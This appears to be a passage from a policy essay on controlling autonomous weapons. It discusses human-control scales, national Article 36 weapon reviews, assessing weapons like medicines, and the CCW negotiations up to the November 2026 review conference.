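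Other scholars have tried to supply the missing standard with a scale adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one end a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at the other a program does both without further human involvement. In between, the program may suggest several targets, propose one for approval, or attack unless a supervisor stops it. By default, a person would have to choose the target, either unaided or from a list. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and circumstances, such as a system that only defends against incoming missiles and has a supervisor who can override it. Each exception would have to preserve a person who can prevent disastrous errors, someone who can bear responsibility, and a human decision behind any attack on people.

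Much like the Oslo Process, this scheme starts from a general restriction, and states must argue for each exception. It would rule out the nine-hour Harpy search unless states agreed otherwise, but would allow the defensive guns that Horowitz and Scharre wanted to protect. Its weakness is that a position on the scale describes who does what, and a person can choose from a computer's list as thoughtlessly as they can press a button. The scheme's proponents therefore add requirements for training and for weapons that give operators understandable reasons, which brings back some of the judgements the scale was supposed to settle.

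### Whether such a ban lasts

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that it could not safely give up an effective weapon while facing Russia, which had never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. None of the three is a member. More than 100 states remain in the treaty, so one departure does not mean that the ban has collapsed. Lithuania's departure does show the limits of a reversed burden of proof, because the treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons but not to persuade anyone.

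Lithuania also argued that cluster munitions were militarily necessary. States that used them had rarely made that case at length during the Oslo Process, which produced the treaty, or in the years before it. Campaigners had put the burden of justifying the weapons on their opponents, who did little to meet it. Supporters of autonomous weapons are unlikely to be so quiet, because they can point to weapons that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link and that react faster than people can.

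A rule about control might hold up better under this pressure. A state could keep many of its weapons and accept limits on how it used them, so it would have less reason to leave. But it could also weaken the rule without leaving, by gradually letting its commanders search larger areas for longer. Lithuania had to give six months' notice of its withdrawal to the other members and the UN Security Council, whereas a longer search time in a classified order might never become public.

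## Getting a rule applied and adopted: national weapon reviews and the UN talks

Campaigners who want to limit a weapon can press each government to apply law it has already accepted, or press governments to adopt a new rule together. Rappert and his co-authors recommended more work on existing law. They thought campaigners had too little money and time to take on every new technology, but that better Article 36 reviews, the legal checks states must make of new weapons, would cover many technologies at once. Diplomats have discussed a new rule for autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014.

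### What the law requires and what states do

States that have joined the protocol must review any weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and must consider whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result, and no international body checks that the review took place. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

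In 2012 Rappert and colleagues could name only seven states with publicly documented review procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the UK and the US. Denmark, France and Germany probably had procedures too but had published no details. Another thirteen, including Russia, Canada and Brazil, had indicated that they might have a process but had not said enough for outsiders to tell. Some states relied on the reviews of larger military powers when they bought weapons, although each state has a duty to do its own check. The count is now fourteen years old and practice may have changed, but secrecy makes it hard to update.

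Many of the states that did review weapons read their duty narrowly. The authors describe four ways of doing so:

- Reviewers mainly check that a weapon does not belong to a category that a treaty already bans, and neglect general rules that are harder to interpret.
- They consider only physical weapons in their normal use, and ignore other ways in which soldiers may use them.
- They leave the decision to military lawyers or a few chosen experts, without consulting people from other relevant fields.
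- They do not reopen the review after seeing what the weapon does in combat.

All four habits cause trouble with autonomous weapons. No treaty bans these weapons as a category, so a reviewer who looks only for banned categories will pass nearly all of them. A commander's control depends on where and for how long the weapon searches, which a review of the device alone can miss. A lawyer needs engineers to explain how a target-recognition program fails, and the program may change after the review.

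Reviewers may also feel pressure to approve a weapon after a ministry has spent years and a lot of money on it. Its supporters are confident about the military advantage, while the long-term harm is still uncertain. The authors warn that reviewers may demand stronger proof of the harm than of the advantage. The authors knew of few if any cases in which a national review had led a state to propose an international standard, or in which harm to civilians had led a state to revisit a review, though officials may have rejected or changed weapons in private.

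This record gives mixed support to the authors' recommendation. There is plenty to improve, but campaigners have little influence over a review process that a government may not admit to having. Official guidance and pledges had not achieved much either. The ICRC published a guide to reviews in 2006, and some states made pledges on the subject in 2007, but in 2011 the ICRC said it knew of no state that had since set up a procedure where none existed before.

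### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a diligent reviewer faces a problem that David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's development, controls are easy to introduce but hard to justify because the harm has not yet happened. By the time the harm is obvious, people have invested money in the technology and built organisations and careers around it, so controls are expensive and meet resistance.

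Rappert and his co-authors doubt that the common response, trying to forecast a technology's effects better, is enough for weapons, because people disagree about what counts as a cost or a benefit and the harm is often irreversible. They follow Collingridge in recommending flexibility, by keeping choices reversible and learning from use. This requires outside scrutiny, a range of expertise, continuing review of how soldiers use the weapon, and a willingness to share the lessons.

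An army could start by buying a few autonomous weapons, restricting where units may use them and keeping enough trained operators to do the job without them. If it dismissed those operators, it would find it much harder to give the weapons up. Even with this flexibility, the army would have to decide which risks are morally acceptable before it used the weapons, because some harms become apparent only when a weapon kills the wrong people.

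### Assessing weapons like medicines

The authors suggest that campaigners could ask governments to assess weapons as if they were medicines. The idea has an official precedent. After British forces used CS smoke widely in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, the government appointed the Himsworth Committee to investigate. In 1971 the committee recommended that officials treat such chemical agents more like drugs than like weapons when deciding whether to approve them.

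Exactly what the committee meant is debatable. Rappert and his co-authors argue that any such system would need at least tests before deployment, in a form that outsiders could examine, and monitoring afterwards. Governments would also publish their evidence and the criteria for their decisions. The later history of CS sprays shows that a government can promise this kind of scrutiny without providing it. Officials approved the sprays without tests of the mixture police would use.

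As an invented example, suppose an army wants a loitering munition that uses a program trained on images to recognise armoured vehicles. Engineers want to show that the program mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target less than once in 1,000 encounters. If they run *n* independent trials without an error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need around 3,000 error-free trials. They run the trials in open country, publish the results and win approval for use in similar terrain.

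Six months later, the enemy starts fitting metal cages to its tanks. The program no longer recognises the tanks, so the engineers retrain it with new images. The munition has the same body, warhead and intended targets, so a reviewer who considers only the physical weapon sees nothing new. But retraining can change how a program responds to objects it used to classify correctly. It might now mistake a lorry with a metal frame for a caged tank, and the original 3,000 trials cannot rule this out.

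Under the medicines approach, the army would treat the new program as a new product. Engineers would repeat the old trials and add lorries and farm machinery to them. A few units would receive the update first, under tight restrictions, and the munition would transmit an image of its target before each strike. Investigators would compare these images with evidence from the ground. If they found too many errors, the army would return to the old program.

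All of this is harder in war. Engineers who release an update every week cannot run 3,000 field trials each time, so they would have to rely on simulations that may not resemble the battlefield. Investigators may not be able to reach the place where a munition exploded. A weapon's victims also have no equivalent of the regulator to which doctors and patients can report a drug's side effects. The comparison is still useful because it shows what evidence an army should have before relying on an update. If the army cannot get that evidence, it could restrict the weapon to places without civilians or have a person choose each target.

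Governments have not settled when an update requires a new review, so the example above falls within a gap in current rules. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects needing more work. It also mentioned tests and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The American delegate said experts had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

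### The CCW talks from 2014 to 2026

In 2012 the CCW was the only international forum with a mandate to discuss many kinds of weapon. Rappert and his co-authors worried that its consensus rule might keep some weapons off the agenda, and predicted that the rule would probably "severely limit" the adoption of new prohibitions or restrictions. They expected campaigners to concentrate on public debate in the short term, hoping this would eventually lead to a forum for formal discussions.

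CCW members put autonomous weapons on the agenda quickly but found it much harder to reach decisions. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the informal expert meetings they held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then created a formal group of governmental experts. In 2018 members agreed to keep talking, but Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018), a republished campaign press release, criticized the talks for having no clear objective and less time than before.

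The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended much the same way. The ICRC and several campaign groups wanted negotiations on a treaty, but states agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the US in particular, and noted that campaigners now thought a separate process might be necessary.

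In 2023 CCW members gave the experts a more definite task, to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Governments could then work on the content of rules and postpone the argument about whether they would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair called it a "monumental result". The report includes an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had long been unable to reach.

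### What happened to "meaningful human control"

The word "meaningful" in the group Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" was dropped during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a background paper from the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When presenting the 2026 report, the chair referred simply to control and human judgement, which people must exercise to ensure they comply with the law of armed conflict.

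"Meaningful" implies a minimum standard, even if people disagree about what it is, whereas "context-appropriate" lets the standard vary with the situation. The 2026 wording ties control to compliance with existing law, so it is harder to use against a weapon that obeys the law but leaves the decision to kill to a machine. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", which gives armies considerable room for interpretation.

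Governments also removed some of the detail that would have made human control easier to assess. Brazil said every earlier draft had mentioned the reliability and predictability of the weapons and the traceability of their use, but the final one did not. These are close to the conditions that Roff and Moyes considered necessary for control. Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions on bias. France and Spain thought the report preserved the plan to prohibit some systems and regulate others, but Cuba said the text did not reflect it.

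Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Two diplomatic sources attributed late changes and deletions to the US and Russia, Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

The campaign for meaningful human control had some success, since by 2026 Russia and the US had both accepted a report that treated human control as important. But the Russian delegate said that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. If each state does, the concept would do little to change what armies already do, and military practice would continue to determine its meaning.

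### The positions before the November conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that CCW members negotiate a treaty within a year. Austria argued that, without common rules, governments would develop a "myriad of national approaches" that could weaken the law. Mexico argued that the experts had already identified the issues needing regulation, so another round of discussion would add little. Both countries wanted the new text to build on the report they had criticised.

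Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also claimed the weapons could reduce the harm of war. The US also considers existing law adequate and, according to Le Poidevin, favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. At the September meeting, its delegate asked for several more years of work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted more time too, and warned against stigmatising emerging technologies.

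Russia's argument leaves the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The consensus rule makes that burden almost impossible to meet, because a single unconvinced government can block agreement even if most others are persuaded. In the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, the burden was on the states that wanted exceptions.

Support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number at nearly 100. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. That vote is not directly comparable with the count of treaty supporters, because the UN has more members than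 the CCW's 128 and a government can support a resolution without wanting a treaty.

There is no equally clear count of opponents. Le Poidevin named Russia, India and Turkey as supporters of the American position in September. A Guardian report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), adds South Korea, Japan, the UK, France and Germany to those who resisted a binding law. The same report says that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, said they supported or were open to a new protocol. France seems to have been more flexible than the list of opponents suggests, since it had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, though this did not commit it to a binding result.

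### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a draft mandate from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee. It proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol, or additional treaty, by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week:

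- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text called for states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding.
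- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold, whose employer Lex International advocates a treaty, holds Russia and the US jointly responsible. The diplomats whom the Guardian interviewed accused Russia of deliberate delay but said that American delegates had looked for a compromise. In both accounts, Russia raised the final objections, and neither account rules out that the US had helped to weaken the text earlier.

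States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not to make it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one because the experts must now work on an instrument and not just its elements. But any state can still block the instrument from becoming a treaty or from being adopted at all.

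The prediction that consensus would limit new prohibitions has therefore held up for autonomous weapons so far. It was a fairly safe prediction in 2012, when CCW members had already spent years discussing cluster munitions without banning them. The Guardian reported that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This overlooks a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but that protocol mainly covers clearing up after a conflict and bans no weapon.

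### Consensus or a separate treaty

Singapore made a strong argument for staying in the CCW when it told the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons did not join. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned that moving them elsewhere could deepen divisions. The CCW includes Russia, the US, China and India, and its experts have produced a description of the weapons that all four accepted. A treaty among countries that have few such weapons might change little on the battlefield.

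But including the main military powers in the talks is useful only if they eventually accept some limits. Twelve years of talks have produced common language but no binding rule, and each compromise has removed something the majority wanted. The states with the most advanced weapons also have the least reason to hurry, since they can keep developing them while the talks continue. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

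The cluster munitions ban is a precedent for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. After a CCW review conference failed to start negotiations on a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to begin a separate process. Russia, Ukraine and the US never joined the resulting treaty, and a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have similar gaps in membership. Those gaps could matter more than they do for cluster munitions, because a country that limits its own weapons might fear facing an enemy whose weapons react faster.

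On balance, the case for a separate treaty is stronger than it was in 2021, because five more years of talks in the CCW have not overcome the same objection. Supporters could keep working in the CCW, where the main military powers might still agree on tests, reviews and records. In the new treaty, they could start from the experts' description of the weapons and restore the requirements for predictability and traceability without Russia's consent. The treaty would bind only its members but would give them a common standard for their own purchases and Article 36 reviews.
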